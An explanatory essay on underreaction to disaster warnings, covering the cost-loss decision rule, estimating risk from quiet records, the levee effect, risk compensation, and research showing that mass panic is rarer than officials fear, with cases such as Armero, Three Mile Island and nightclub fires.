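# Normalcy Bias and Complacency Before Unprecedented Disasters

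## What counts as underreaction to a warning

People underreact to a warning when they do less than was justified, given what they knew at the time about the probability of the danger, the stakes and the burden of acting. Researchers have looked for underreaction among households, emergency officials, banks and governments, especially before unprecedented events, which are larger than or different in kind from anything in the experience or official records of those warned. A popular explanation is normalcy bias, a proposed tendency to read signs of danger as normal and so to disbelieve or play down a warning. Other explanations involve the warning itself, the lack of anything useful to do, or what officials and firms stood to lose by acting.

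On the night of 13 November 1985, the Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz erupted and melted part of its ice, causing a lahar (a fast flow of water, mud and rock) that buried the town of Armero. About six hours earlier, a regional emergency committee had named Armero among the towns that should prepare to evacuate. An estimated 22,000 people in Armero died, according to the National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991), part of a study by a US team that visited Colombia afterwards.

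Whether inaction was a mistake should be judged only by what people could have known at the time. The death toll cannot be the test, because the outcome of a decision does not reliably show whether it was sound.

### The cost-loss rule

The usual test comes from weather forecasting. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a weather model, credits it to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. Somebody who takes protective action pays a cost C, whether or not the event comes. Somebody who does nothing pays nothing if the event stays away and loses L if it comes. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average and acting costs C. Acting is the cheaper course whenever pL is greater than C, which is the same as:

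p > C / L

L includes only the loss that acting would prevent. If a flood will ruin the house whether or not the family leaves, L does not include the loss of the house.

Suppose a family loses 1 unit by leaving, and an avoidable 100 units if it stays and the flood comes. It should then leave whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 1%. If the true chance is 5% and the family faces twenty such warnings, it loses 20 units by leaving every time and an average of 100 by staying every time. Leaving therefore cuts the expected loss by a factor of five, even though on average nineteen of the twenty departures turn out to be unnecessary.

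Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, put prices on Aesop's fable. Each alarm costs $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10, while a wolf would take three sheep worth $600 in total. The boy should therefore shout even when he thinks a wolf is only 10% likely, and as many as 90% of his alarms could be false without any fault in his judgement. The villagers in the story lost patience when about 67% of his alarms were false.

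The phrase "false alarm" hides this. The National Academies' *Forecasting Eruptions* (2017) separates a forecast, which gives a probability, from a prediction, which turns out either correct or incorrect. One dry night refutes a prediction of a flood but counts for almost nothing against a forecast of 5%. (Whether people come to ignore later warnings is an empirical matter; Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, reports that response usually holds up after a single false alarm if the public understands why it happened.)

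Real numbers are harder to find. In *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, Marzocchi and Woo (2009) applied the rule to the towns around Vesuvius. They based the price of a life saved on a scheme that offered families €30,000, or about €8,600 a person, to move out of the most exposed zone. A long-term resident has roughly a 1% chance of dying in an eruption, so the authorities were in effect willing to pay about €860,000 per life, which Marzocchi and Woo rounded down to €800,000. Three months away from home costs about €8,000 a person. If every evacuee would otherwise have died, the threshold would be 8,000/800,000, or 1%. But simulations suggested that a single pyroclastic flow, an avalanche of hot gas and ash, would strike only 10 to 20% of the surrounding area. They therefore assumed that the order would save one evacuee in ten, which raised the threshold to 10%.

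The threshold for acting on a warning depends on who is deciding and what they would have to do. Many people in Armero could have walked to higher ground in less than half an hour. A night on a wet hillside is a much smaller burden than three months away from a home near Naples, so a far smaller chance of disaster would have justified it. But people face the choice repeatedly. Ruiz had been restless for a year, and sleeping on the hill every night of that year would have been a great hardship for a family. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) addresses this kind of repeated choice. The operator of a bridge revises the estimate of its condition at each interval and warns once the expected loss from a collapse exceeds the cost of warning.

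The rule has limits. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states that it assumes calibrated forecasts, meaning that about 5% of the events given a 5% chance should happen. The rule also minimises the average cost, so a household that could never recover from the loss has reason to act below the threshold. Nor does it specify whose losses count. A volcanologist who calls for an evacuation too early risks the blame for a false alarm, while residents bear the consequences of a call that comes too late. Marzocchi and Woo observe that a 5% chance looks like thin evidence to the scientist but may be intolerable to the person living under the volcano. An official can therefore act rationally given the consequences he faces himself and still underreact to the danger others face.

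### What a record without the event shows

When an event has never happened, many people estimate its probability from experience, such as living in a valley for sixty years without seeing a flood.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic method for estimating the chance of an event from such a record. It starts by treating every value of the yearly chance p, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. A run of n quiet years has probability (1 − p)^n, so a long run shifts the weight towards small values of p. The chance of the event next year is the average of p under the new weights, which is 1/(n + 2). After 60 quiet years, that is 1 in 62, or 1.6%.

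The "rule of three" gives an upper limit, not an estimate, for the chance of an event that has not yet happened. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had yet to see a particular disaster in the operating theatre. The limit is the chance p at which n trials would pass without the event only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very nearly 3/n for n above 30. Sixty years without a flood therefore give a 95% upper bound of about 5% a year. If many valleys each had a 5% yearly chance of flooding, about one in twenty would still stay dry for sixty years.

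By the earlier threshold, protection that costs 1 a year and would prevent a loss of 100 is worthwhile whenever the yearly chance of a flood exceeds 1%. A lifetime without a flood is weak evidence that precautions are a waste of money, because Laplace's estimate is still above 1% after 60 quiet years. The estimate drops below 1% only after 99 years, and the upper bound only after 300.

Neither figure should be trusted very far, because the estimate depends strongly on the starting assumption, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) showed in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Laplace's even spread puts half of its initial weight on yearly chances above 50%, which hardly anyone would believe of a rare flood. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for an analyst who claims no prior knowledge, puts more weight near 0 and 1. After sixty quiet years it gives about 0.8%,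 which is enough to reverse the decision in the example. Winkler and his colleagues prefer to use outside knowledge. In their medical case, none of 167 patients had reacted badly to a new contrast agent, and the rule of three gave an upper limit of 1.8% for the risk. Starting from the old agent's known risk of 0.15%, they estimated the new agent's risk at 0.022%. For a valley, the outside knowledge might be old chronicles, sediments, or the history of a nearby valley.

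They also warned against using the upper bound as an estimate. A newborn girl tested positive in a screening programme that had already produced about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% when calculated with the rule-of-three upper bound on the test's false-positive rate, but 5.3% with their best estimate of that rate. Using the upper bound therefore understated her risk. People could likewise underestimate the danger when a siren sounds for the first time, if they assumed the highest false-alarm rate consistent with its long silence.

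Both calculations assume that the years are independent, that the event is equally likely every year, and that someone would have noticed and recorded it. On the last point, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, recommends checking any count of zero by asking how thoroughly anyone looked, how many patients they covered, and for how long.

Laplace's formula assumes a constant chance of eruption, but the chance at Ruiz was changing. The volcano had been dormant for 69 years, according to PreventionWeb's *Colombia*, and for 69 quiet years the formula gives a chance of 1 in 71. Scientific American's *November 13, 1985* describes intense earthquakes from November 1984, probably a sign of magma rising, and activity that grew through most of the following year. The quiet decades were therefore evidence about a volcano in a different state. The town also stood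 on the deposits of a lahar from 1845, and the authorities had heard this, so a longer record did include such a disaster, though nobody alive remembered it.

Laplace knew that knowledge of the mechanism overrides the formula. *The sun always rises?* (2009) quotes his notorious calculation that, after 1,826,213 recorded days, one could bet 1,826,214 to one on tomorrow's sunrise. He immediately added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands the regularity of days and seasons. At Ruiz, knowledge of the mechanism instead showed that the danger was greater than the count of quiet years implied.

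### Four kinds of non-response

Accounts of disasters often describe people as "ignoring" a warning. The word covers four different things: not hearing the warning, not believing it, believing it but not acting, and being unable to act. The evening in Armero provides evidence on each, though the National Research Council cautions that accounts differ and that some of what happened is unknown because the people who knew it died.

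Many people probably never heard a warning. Thunder may have masked the sounds of the volcano, and the electricity kept failing. The investigators found no reports of a systematic effort to alert large numbers of residents, and thought many were likely unaware of anything that happened after ash fell that afternoon. At about 9:45 p.m., the regional director of Civil Defence tried to radio an evacuation order to the town but could not get through.

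Others heard a warning but did not believe it applied to them. By one account, the mayor was telling someone over his ham radio that he saw little danger when the mud swept him away. The content of the warnings matters here, as well as any psychological bias. Officials told the investigators that some had expected only ash, or a flood like a recent one that had done modest damage. The mayor had reportedly expected a slow mudflow that would leave plenty of time. Public information had included too little about mudflows, and earlier that day a priest and radio broadcasts had urged people to stay calm. Scientists understood the risk well, but the National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano* (1991) reports that the local city officials never did.

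Cases in which people believed a warning but did not act on it are harder to document. The regional Red Cross reportedly ordered an evacuation at about 7:30 p.m. If all the reported alerts got through, which the investigators could not confirm, the Red Cross, Civil Defence and police in Armero knew that the regional committee took the threat seriously. No general alert followed. Some families left during the evening, but most treated the uncertainty as a reason to carry on as usual, and nobody knows how many of them were privately worried.

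Other people could do nothing by the time they understood the danger. Many survivors were asleep at 11 p.m. and woke to neighbours running and shouting after the first surge of mud had arrived. The streets were dark, gas stores were exploding, and most families had no car, though people near high ground could still escape on foot.

The cost-loss rule shows why these distinctions matter. Someone who never heard the warning had no decision to make about it. For someone with no way out, the avoidable loss is zero, so acting is not worthwhile however likely the disaster is. Only disbelief and inaction can be underreactions by the person warned, and even disbelief may be reasonable if the message was vague or came from a poor source. An institution that had months to prepare may still have underreacted if it failed to reach people or give them a way out. At Armero, the lahar struck two days before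 a meeting scheduled for 15 November to settle, among other things, how local officials would pass a warning to the public.

### The selection problem

Nearly everything known about ignored warnings comes from disasters that happened. After a flood, investigators search the files and find the memo that nobody acted on, but no commission investigates when a town ignores a warning and the river does not flood.

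Studying only the towns that flood distorts judgments about underreaction. Suppose 1,000 towns each ignore a flood warning, with the cost of leaving still 1 per town and the avoidable loss 100. If the true chance of a flood is 5%, about 50 towns flood. Ignoring the warnings costs 5,000 in all, against 1,000 for leaving, so the towns have underreacted badly. If the true chance is 0.5%, about five towns flood, and ignoring the warnings costs 500 against 1,000, so the towns were right to stay. In both cases, every inquiry into a flood finds an ignored warning. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing about the 950 or 995 towns where nothing happened, which nobody studies.

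Warnings that people heeded also get overlooked. A successful evacuation leaves fewer dead and so a less dramatic story, and an evacuation looks like a blunder if no disaster follows. Marzocchi and Woo give the example of Tungurahua in Ecuador, where volcanologists in 1999 preferred to alert early, accepting some loss of credibility, and their alert led to a temporary evacuation.

Some models exclude false alarms by assuming that a crisis will eventually come. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) makes this assumption in working out when an intelligence analyst should raise an alert, and applies the method to Pearl Harbor. An alert in that model can be premature but never false. This may be a fair simplification for two powers already drifting towards war, but it is a poor one for a danger that might never arrive.

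Weather forecasters can do better because they have records of many ordinary days. The road-icing study compares the cost of following its forecasts with the costs of always protecting the road and never protecting it, including on days without ice. No such archive exists for unprecedented events, so researchers can only reconstruct, hour by hour, what people knew and what they could still do.

By that standard, the answer for Armero changed during the evening. At 5 p.m. the case for leaving depended on how likely disaster was, and no surviving account gives that probability. The National Research Council doubted that people would have heeded a call to go out into the dark and rain for a vague reason. By about 10:30 p.m. a Civil Defence official upstream in Líbano was advising a colleague in Armero to leave, and other radio messages reported that the flow was on its way. Disaster was then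 close to certain, but the mud was still at least half an hour away, and many residents could have reached high ground in less time. For anyone the message reached, no plausible hardship or risk in walking uphill could justify waiting.

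## Flood defences and the complacency they create, from 1945

How badly a flood hurts a community depends in large part on decisions people made decades earlier about where to build and whether to insure. A levee, an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it, can change both decisions. Because it stops the frequent small floods, people build more behind it and take fewer precautions, so the rare flood that gets past it does more damage. Researchers call this the levee effect.

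### Gilbert White's floodplains

Later writers usually trace the idea to the geographer Gilbert White. In *Human Adjustment to Floods*, White (1945) argued that "flood losses are largely acts of man", because in most places the rivers had changed little while people had moved into their path. Each year, floods were costing the United States at least $75 million and killing about 83 people. Since 1917 the federal government had mainly asked engineers whether a levee or dam would be worth its cost. White described eight ways of adjusting to floods, including insurance, emergency plans, sturdier buildings and changes in land use, and objected that federal policy neglected most of them.

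White's claims about defences were more cautious than his reputation suggests. He wrote that reservoirs and channel works might encourage building on the floodplain and so raise average losses, but he called the evidence meagre. He thought levees had apparently caused no major change in how cities used their land. He objected to levees in particular because a flood that overtops one does the maximum damage, whereas reservoirs and channel works still reduce a flood too large for them to contain. In a later account, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, the agency responsible for much of the country's flood control, went further and credited White with demonstrating that defences can increase the damage when unsuspecting people develop the land behind them. White told an interviewer that his main finding was instead that the best use of a resource can be found only by considering the whole range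 of options.

He was firmer about incentives. The federal government paid for most of the protection and much of the relief, while landowners, some of them speculators, kept the gains from rising land values. Congress had not required limits on building in return. Landowners in that position can have reason to build on a floodplain even if they judge the flood risk correctly.

White also thought that some people preferred not to think about floods. He expected owners to resist paying insurance premiums in dry years, when floods seemed remote. Some communities turned down federal help with levees, partly because a levee would have reminded them of a hazard they wanted to forget. Yet he thought that living behind a levee could be wise, and one of his examples was New Orleans, sixty years before its levees failed in Hurricane Katrina.

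### Familiar floods and the safe development paradox

Robert Kates, a student of White's, reported in 1962 that people on floodplains relied heavily on experience, and that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about. Burton, Kates and White extended the argument to natural hazards in general in *The Environment as Hazard*, first published in 1978. On this account, people can fully expect a flood and still be unprepared, because they expect one of a familiar size, as some officials in Armero did. A levee stops the small floods, so residents have less experience of flooding to draw on.

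Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, returned the emphasis to government. His "safe development paradox" is that the federal government substantially increased the potential for catastrophic losses in hazardous areas by trying to make them safer. His "local government paradox" is that local officials give too little attention to reducing the danger, although their own residents suffer most in a disaster. White's point about money helps explain why. A town gains taxpayers from new housing, while the national government pays for much of the levee and the recovery.

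### How safer land can produce larger losses

Suppose 100 houses stand on land with a 5% chance of flooding each year, and any flood would destroy all of them. The expected loss is 0.05 × 100, or 5 houses a year. A levee then cuts the yearly chance to 0.5%, and the expected loss falls to half a house a year. Over the following decades, developers build on the protected land until it holds 2,000 houses. A flood would now destroy 2,000 houses instead of 100, and the expected loss is 0.005 × 2,000, or 10 houses a year, twice what it was before the levee.

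Residents have little reason to notice the change. Behind the levee, about three in four such communities would go sixty years without a flood, compared with one in twenty when the annual chance of flooding was 5%. People who remember the last flood die or move away, and newcomers have never seen their street flooded.

Much of the residents' confidence is justified, because the yearly chance of a flood fell by nine-tenths, to 0.5%. It becomes complacency when they treat the remaining chance as zero. For a $300,000 house that a flood would destroy, a 0.5% chance means an expected loss of $1,500 a year. A family that cancels its insurance because thirty years have passed without a flood is ignoring that loss. Another family might know the risk, insure against it and still decide the location is worth it.

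The comparison with the original 100 houses can also mislead, since the town might have grown anyway. If 500 houses would have stood there without the levee, the levee reduced the expected loss from 25 houses a year to 10. In this example, the levee raised expected losses only if fewer than 200 houses would have stood there without it.

### Models of a town and its river

Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013) described this process with equations in *Socio-hydrology*. Their model tracks the size of a settlement (G), its distance from the river (D), the height of its levees (H), its residents' awareness of flood risk (M), and the share of the settlement that a flood destroys (F, from 0 to 1).

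Between floods, awareness decays in proportion to its current level:

dM/dt = −0.05 M

At that rate it halves in about 15 years. A flood raises M by F if the town leaves its levees alone, but by only half of F if the town raises them, because the new work reassures people. Awareness then affects where people live:

dD/dt = (M − D/λ) × φ/√G

Here λ is 12 km, M is the town's flood awareness, and φ sets how fast people can build new property. The town gradually moves towards a distance of λM from the river, and a large town moves more slowly than a small one. Suppose a flood destroys 40% of a town with no previous awareness. If the town does not raise its levees, M rises to 0.4 and the town starts moving towards a distance of 4.8 km. If it does raise them, M rises only to 0.2 and the distance is 2.4 km. After fifteen years without a flood, the 2.4 km shrinks to about 1.2 km.

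The town raises its levees after a flood if the damage exceeded the cost of the work and the town can still afford it. Higher levees confine the river, which raises the water level in later floods. White had described the same problem on the Illinois and Yazoo rivers, where neighbouring districts' levees raised flood crests by several feet.

The researchers used the model to simulate 2,000 years in an imaginary town, with cheap, moderately priced and very expensive levees. When the town could never afford levees, it had frequent, moderate floods. Cheap levees prevented the small floods, but the rare floods that remained destroyed a larger share of the town. The effect on prosperity depended on how well the levees lasted. If they lost about half their height over 200 years, the town grew least with cheap levees. If they lost only about 5%, it grew most with cheap levees despite catastrophic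 floods, so a disastrous flood does not prove that a levee was a bad investment.

Di Baldassarre and colleagues' model cannot test whether levees cause complacency, because its equations assume that they do. In the model, awareness rises only after a flood, never because of an official warning or a map. That assumption has some support. In one set of interviews with 400 people in flood-prone areas, 90% named past floods as the main source of their awareness and only 5% mentioned official information. Di Baldassarre and colleagues call the model an "educated hypothesis" and say that it should not be used to make predictions about a particular place. They illustrate it with Occhiobello, a town on the river Po in Italy, where population and levee height rose together until a levee failed in 1951. The authorities then built higher levees, and the population began to grow again.

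Researchers later modelled communities that respond to floods and remember them in different ways. Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2015), in *Debates—Perspectives on socio-hydrology*, found that "green" societies, which move away from the river instead of building levees, tend to suffer less when floods become more frequent. Ridolfi, Mondino and Di Baldassarre (2021), in *Hydrological risk*, simulated how changes in flood memory alter the distance between settlements and rivers.

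### Evidence from real levees

To test the effect, researchers have to estimate what people would have built without the levee. Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, did this by comparing the change in housebuilding where a levee went up with the change over the same period where none did, a method called difference-in-differences. New levees increased the rate of residential development by more than 50%. The effect weakened with time, but some of it lasted for decades.

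An effect of that size is large, but much smaller than the growth in the worked example. Suppose a floodplain with 100 houses would gain 10 houses a year without a levee and 15 a year with one. After fifty years it has 850 houses instead of 600. With the same flood chances as before, the expected loss is about 4 houses a year with the levee, compared with 30 without it. The extra building would cancel the benefit only if the levee had cut the chance of flooding by about 30% or less. A flood would still destroy 250 more houses than it would have without the levee.

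*Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* compares urban growth behind levees with growth in the surrounding areas, using thousands of levee systems in the US National Levee Database and about seventy years of annual land-use data. Growth sped up more behind the levees, and the effect could be stronger in the central and western United States. The researchers take this as evidence that people had come to see the floodplain as more habitable. However, land-use data do not record beliefs. People who understood the remaining risk would also build more on land that levees had made safer, and officials may have put levees where they already expected growth.

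White's impression that levees changed little in cities may still hold where the riverside was already built up. Natomas, a district of Sacramento, was largely undeveloped floodplain when its levee went up, and developers then built extensively behind it. Nicholas Pinter, a flood researcher at UC Davis, regards that as a mistake. He thinks levees are appropriate when they protect dense, high-value areas where people and buildings are already present.

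House prices provide weaker evidence. Bradt and Aldy (2023), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, compared repeated sales of the same homes and found that values rose by 3% in areas protected by a levee and fell by 1% in nearby areas where the levee increased the risk of flooding. The rise shows that buyers valued the protection, but it cannot show whether they overestimated it. A small rise could mean that they understood the levee's limits, or that they already paid little attention to floods.

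National totals are even harder to interpret. Knox (2022) notes that US flood losses were much higher in the second half of the twentieth century than in the first, despite billions of dollars spent on defences. The country also had more people and more property to lose, so the rise alone does not show that the defences caused it.

### Risk compensation on the road

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure makes one feel protected, as when somebody cancels their flood insurance after a levee goes up. A family that moves into a new house behind the levee may be as careful as before and still add to the damage a flood could do. The levee effect covers both cases, but studies of housebuilding mostly measure the new arrivals.

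The best-known claim about risk compensation concerns cars. Engineering studies had implied that annual road deaths in the United States would be 20% higher without legally required safety devices. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that other changes, including riskier driving, had offset virtually the whole benefit. Some of his data suggested that the rules had saved people inside cars but caused more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

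Studies of seat belts and helmets have given little support to risk compensation, the idea that people take more risks when they feel protected. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared seat-belt use and road deaths across the United States. They found that belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and saw no significant evidence that wearing one made people drive more carelessly. Of the 23 studies in a 2019 review of bicycle helmets by Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues, 18 found no support for risk compensation, three had mixed results, and two supported it. Those two came from the same laboratory.

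Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering (2006) found that neither airbags nor antilock brakes had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had responded to the extra safety by driving faster. Estimates of how much of the safety benefit is offset by drivers' behaviour therefore range from no detectable amount to nearly all of it, depending on the device and the method.

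Drivers would have to change their behaviour a great deal to cancel the full benefit of a seat belt. If a belt halves the chance of dying in a crash, they would have to crash twice as often. If they crashed 10% more often, deaths would still fall by 45% instead of 50%. Drivers who wear belts also still have reasons to avoid crashes, such as injury and the cost of repairs. The number of houses behind a levee can keep growing for decades without any resident becoming more careless, so evidence about drivers is a poor guide to how much construction a levee will attract.

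## The belief that warnings cause panic, from the 1950s

People who live behind a levee grow complacent over years without a flood, and a warning is the obvious way to interrupt that. But officials have often delayed or softened warnings because they expected people to panic, and they have also worried that they would lose the public's trust if they raised a false alarm. Either fear can make a disaster worse, since people who get a late or reassuring warning may have little chance to respond well.

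### The search for mass panic

At the end of the Second World War, US researchers studied how people in German and Japanese cities had behaved under bombing. *Panic* (Clarke, 2002) reports that they found little chaos apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm. In the 1950s, government agencies preparing for the new weapons funded similar research on peacetime disasters. Teams from the University of Chicago and elsewhere went to places hit by tornadoes, floods and explosions, and again rarely found mass panic. *Most People Don't Panic When Disaster Strikes* (Science News, 1957) brought the findings to general readers.

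The teams more often found people who would not leave. Quarantelli and Dynes (1971), in *Images of Disaster Behavior*, describe the response to Hurricane Carla, which struck the Gulf coast in 1961. More than half a million people left coastal areas of Texas and Louisiana, by far the largest evacuation in recent American history at that time. But about 35% of residents stayed in their homes and another 22% stayed within their communities, even though 52% of the population had more than four days' warning. In a New England city that two hurricanes hit in quick succession, only 4% of the inhabitants evacuated each time. Some of those who stayed may have been safe where they were, so these figures do not measure underreaction, but they are strong evidence against the idea that warnings make whole towns flee in panic.

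Families also tended to leave together. When a flood threatened Denver in 1965 and people had to get out suddenly, 92% of family members left as a group.

Researchers found far less panic than the media had reported in two famous cases. Newspapers reported that Americans had fled in large numbers from Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, points out that only about 12% of the audience thought it might be real news, and that the stories of flight came from sensational press reports, not from the survey usually cited for them. A Swedish station later broadcast a fictitious report of an accident at the Barsebäck nuclear plant, and within an hour other media announced widespread panic. A systematic survey found that fewer than 10% of listeners had believed the programme, fewer than 1% had done anything in response, and nobody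 had fled.

### What counts as panic

Whether warnings cause panic depends largely on how panic is defined. In *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli defined it as an acute fear reaction, marked by a loss of self-control, that leads to non-social and non-rational flight. "Non-social" means that people drop their ordinary ties and obligations, as when parents abandon their young children to save themselves. He thought people panic only if they believe they might be trapped, feel powerless to deal with the threat, and feel alone in facing it.

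The word "might" matters because flight requires some hope of escape. Miners behind a collapsed tunnel do not panic in this sense if they see no way out. A hurricane warning two days ahead does not meet the conditions either, because people still have time and open roads. A fire in a crowded room with a blocked door could meet all of them.

Later research contradicted part of Quarantelli's own account. Aguirre (2025), in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, reviews studies of evacuations and concludes that most people who flee remain concerned about others. Mawson (2005) argues that people who flee often move towards familiar people and places, which may not be safe. If panic requires people to abandon one another, it will be rare almost by definition. Quarantelli came to doubt that the term belonged in social science, and told Clarke that nearly 700 field studies had produced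 only "a very few marginal instances" of anything like panic.

However, a low count across all disasters does not show how often people panic when the conditions for it are present. D. D. Smith was at the Tower of London when a bomb exploded in one of its rooms in July 1974, and he interviewed the survivors. Aguirre reports that 80 people were in the room, and that Smith judged that 20 had panicked and another 20 had acted confusedly. One bombing cannot establish a general rate, but a quarter of the people in the room is more than a marginal share.

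### The Beverly Hills Supper Club

In May 1977 a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Southgate, Kentucky, killed 165 people. About 1,200 people were in its Cabaret Room, which had one exit at the front and two at the sides. When staff told them to leave, a handful tried the front exit, met smoke and fire, and turned back. The others lined up calmly at the side exits, where all the deaths in the room later occurred. Once smoke and flames entered, some people screamed, pushed and jumped over tables.

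In 1978, a grand jury blamed the "panic" of the victims of the 1977 Beverly Hills Supper Club fire. But the jurors also noted that patrons had stayed seated after being told they should leave, until conditions in the room made the need obvious, which for some was too late. A newspaper chronology in US Deadly Events' *1977 — May 28, Beverly Hills Supper Club Fire, Southgate, Kentucky* includes both statements.

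The sociologist Norris Johnson re-examined the interviews in the police records for *Panic and the Breakdown of Social Order* (1987) and found no support for the theory that people had fought each other without restraint. People did push, but most remained orderly and many helped others. Clarke concludes that more people would have escaped if they had felt urgency sooner.

Some people may also have died because they were loyal to their companions. In later work on the same fire, Johnson and William Feinberg found that members of larger groups were more likely to die, with a correlation of 0.79 between group size and the probability of death. Aguirre and his colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.86, for the 2003 Station nightclub fire in Rhode Island, which killed 100 of the 465 people inside. People who had come alone had the lowest death rate. A likely explanation is that friends and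 relatives lost time looking for one another. However, large groups at the Station also travelled further through the building before trying to escape, so the correlation doesn't measure the effect of searching alone.

Interviews after a fire can also be unreliable. Survivors of the Station fire said they had not panicked but people around them had. The state's chief medical officer at the scene had more direct evidence, and told Aguirre that the bodies showed no marks from the blows expected in a violent struggle.

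### How the fear of panic changes warnings

Officials who believe that people cannot handle bad news have a reason to delay a warning. Quarantelli and Dynes explained that, by this reasoning, officials should hold the warning back until the expected damage from the disaster is about as large as the damage from the panic.

Suppose a flood has a 5% chance of happening, and an early warning would save 100 lives if it did. The warning then saves 5 lives on average. If a panic would kill 10 people, an official should stay silent only if the warning is more than 50% likely to cause one. If the chance of panic is 1%, the warning causes an average of 0.1 deaths. An official who badly overestimates the chance of panic can therefore reason correctly from that belief and still leave people in danger.

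This belief has led organisations to withhold information about danger. For decades before 1938, the US Weather Bureau kept the word "tornado" out of its public forecasts, largely for fear of alarming people. *Victim Responses to Disaster*, a set of teaching notes on emergency management, asks students whether people's behaviour in the Galveston hurricane undermines the reason for the ban. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, representatives of the utility did not tell the public, or even government officials, how serious the situation was. Clarke reports that they were trying to "ease the level of panic and concern".

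Delay is most dangerous when people have only minutes to act. *Crowd facilities, management and communications in disasters* reviews official inquiries into the crush at the Hillsborough football ground and several major fires, including those at the Beverly Hills club and King's Cross station in London. It links a pattern of late warnings to misconceptions about panic. However, a late warning does not by itself show the motive, and the same is true of the late alarm in Germany's Ahr valley in 2021 and of official reassurance about AI. A company may also play down an accident to protect its business, then say it did not want to cause panic because that sounds more respectable.

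In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) redirected the accusation of panic from the public to the people in charge, who, they argued, may fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves. They drew on their own research into the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. The writer Rebecca Solnit popularised their term "elite panic", and credits them with it in an interview that Schneier quotes in *Elite Panic*.

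Officials' own statements strongly support the claim that they fear panic. Officials can plausibly cause alarm too, since people who catch an authority hiding one danger have reason to suspect it of hiding others. It is harder to show that officials themselves panic. An official who imposes needless restrictions out of fear has not fled or abandoned his family, so he does not meet Quarantelli's definition of panic. Using a looser definition for officials than for the public would guarantee that officials appear more prone to panic. Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive".

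### Three Mile Island and other counter-evidence

On 30 March 1979, two days after the Three Mile Island accident began, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave. The advice covered a few thousand people. Cynthia Flynn's *Three Mile Island Telephone Survey* (1979), carried out for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, estimated that about 144,000 people left from within fifteen miles. Geographers gave the name "evacuation shadow" to departures from well outside the area that officials meant to evacuate.

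Quarantelli and Dynes wrote in 1971 that most people would probably not move at all when warned. Three Mile Island was a clear exception, and planners who expect people to stay put could find the roads full. The evacuation was hardly panic in the 1954 sense, however, because most households arranged transport and somewhere to stay.

Leaving was not obviously an overreaction either. Officials had given contradictory accounts, and experts were openly discussing whether hydrogen inside the reactor might explode. If a family considered a few days away one-thousandth as bad as the radiation exposure it would avoid, the cost-loss rule would justify leaving at any chance of exposure above 0.1%. Few families near the plant could have ruled out a chance that small from what they had heard. The release of radiation turned out to be small, but nobody knew that when the governor spoke that Friday.

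People can die in a crowd crush without anybody losing self-control. Eleven people died outside a concert by The Who in Cincinnati in December 1979, where about 8,000 were waiting at an entrance that could not safely hold them. Around 25 people fell after the doors opened. Some people nearby formed a cordon to protect them, but those further back kept pushing because they could not see what had happened. Johnson rejected panic as the cause in *Panic at "The Who Concert Stampede"* (1987), based on interviews with concertgoers and police. In other crushes, people do flee in terror. Clarke describes a football match in Ghana in 2001 at which police fired tear gas into a crowd of about 30,000 while the exits were locked, and 130 people died. Their fear was reasonable, and far fewer people would have died if the exits had been open.

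Shortages can arise in a similar way. Suppose each household in a town normally buys one pack of toilet paper every four weeks. If news of a shortage leads every household to buy its next pack this week, demand is four times the usual level and the shelves empty, although nobody has bought more than one pack. Bank runs work the same way, because depositors who expect others to withdraw their money have good reason to go first. Johnson studied the 1985 run on the Home State Savings Bank in Cincinnati and found that people there mostly followed ordinary social rules. Such behaviour can still do serious damage, so officials have good reason to worry about it.

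"Panic is a myth" is close to true in the sense that warnings of natural disasters seldom cause selfish, uncontrolled flight. But people sometimes flee in terror, leave in larger numbers than officials want, or cause harm by all doing the same thing at once. *The First 72 Hours*, a guide to the early response to disasters, says more carefully that panic can happen but is uncommon. Clarke concedes that nobody has surveyed all disasters, so the frequency of panic remains a judgement by experienced observers. For most warnings, that judgement is enough to make withholding them a poor policy. Where exits are few, it is better to warn people earlier, before they have to compete for the doors.

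### Do false alarms destroy trust?

Officials who accept that people will stay calm may still withhold a warning for fear of being wrong. The best-known experiments on false alarms appear in *Cry Wolf* (1984), by the Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled the threat, and then threatened them again. Their physical reactions, such as changes in heart rate, were weaker the second time. Breznitz called this loss of credibility the false alarm effect. However, his volunteers could do little except wait, and people who react less strongly to a warning may still take shelter.

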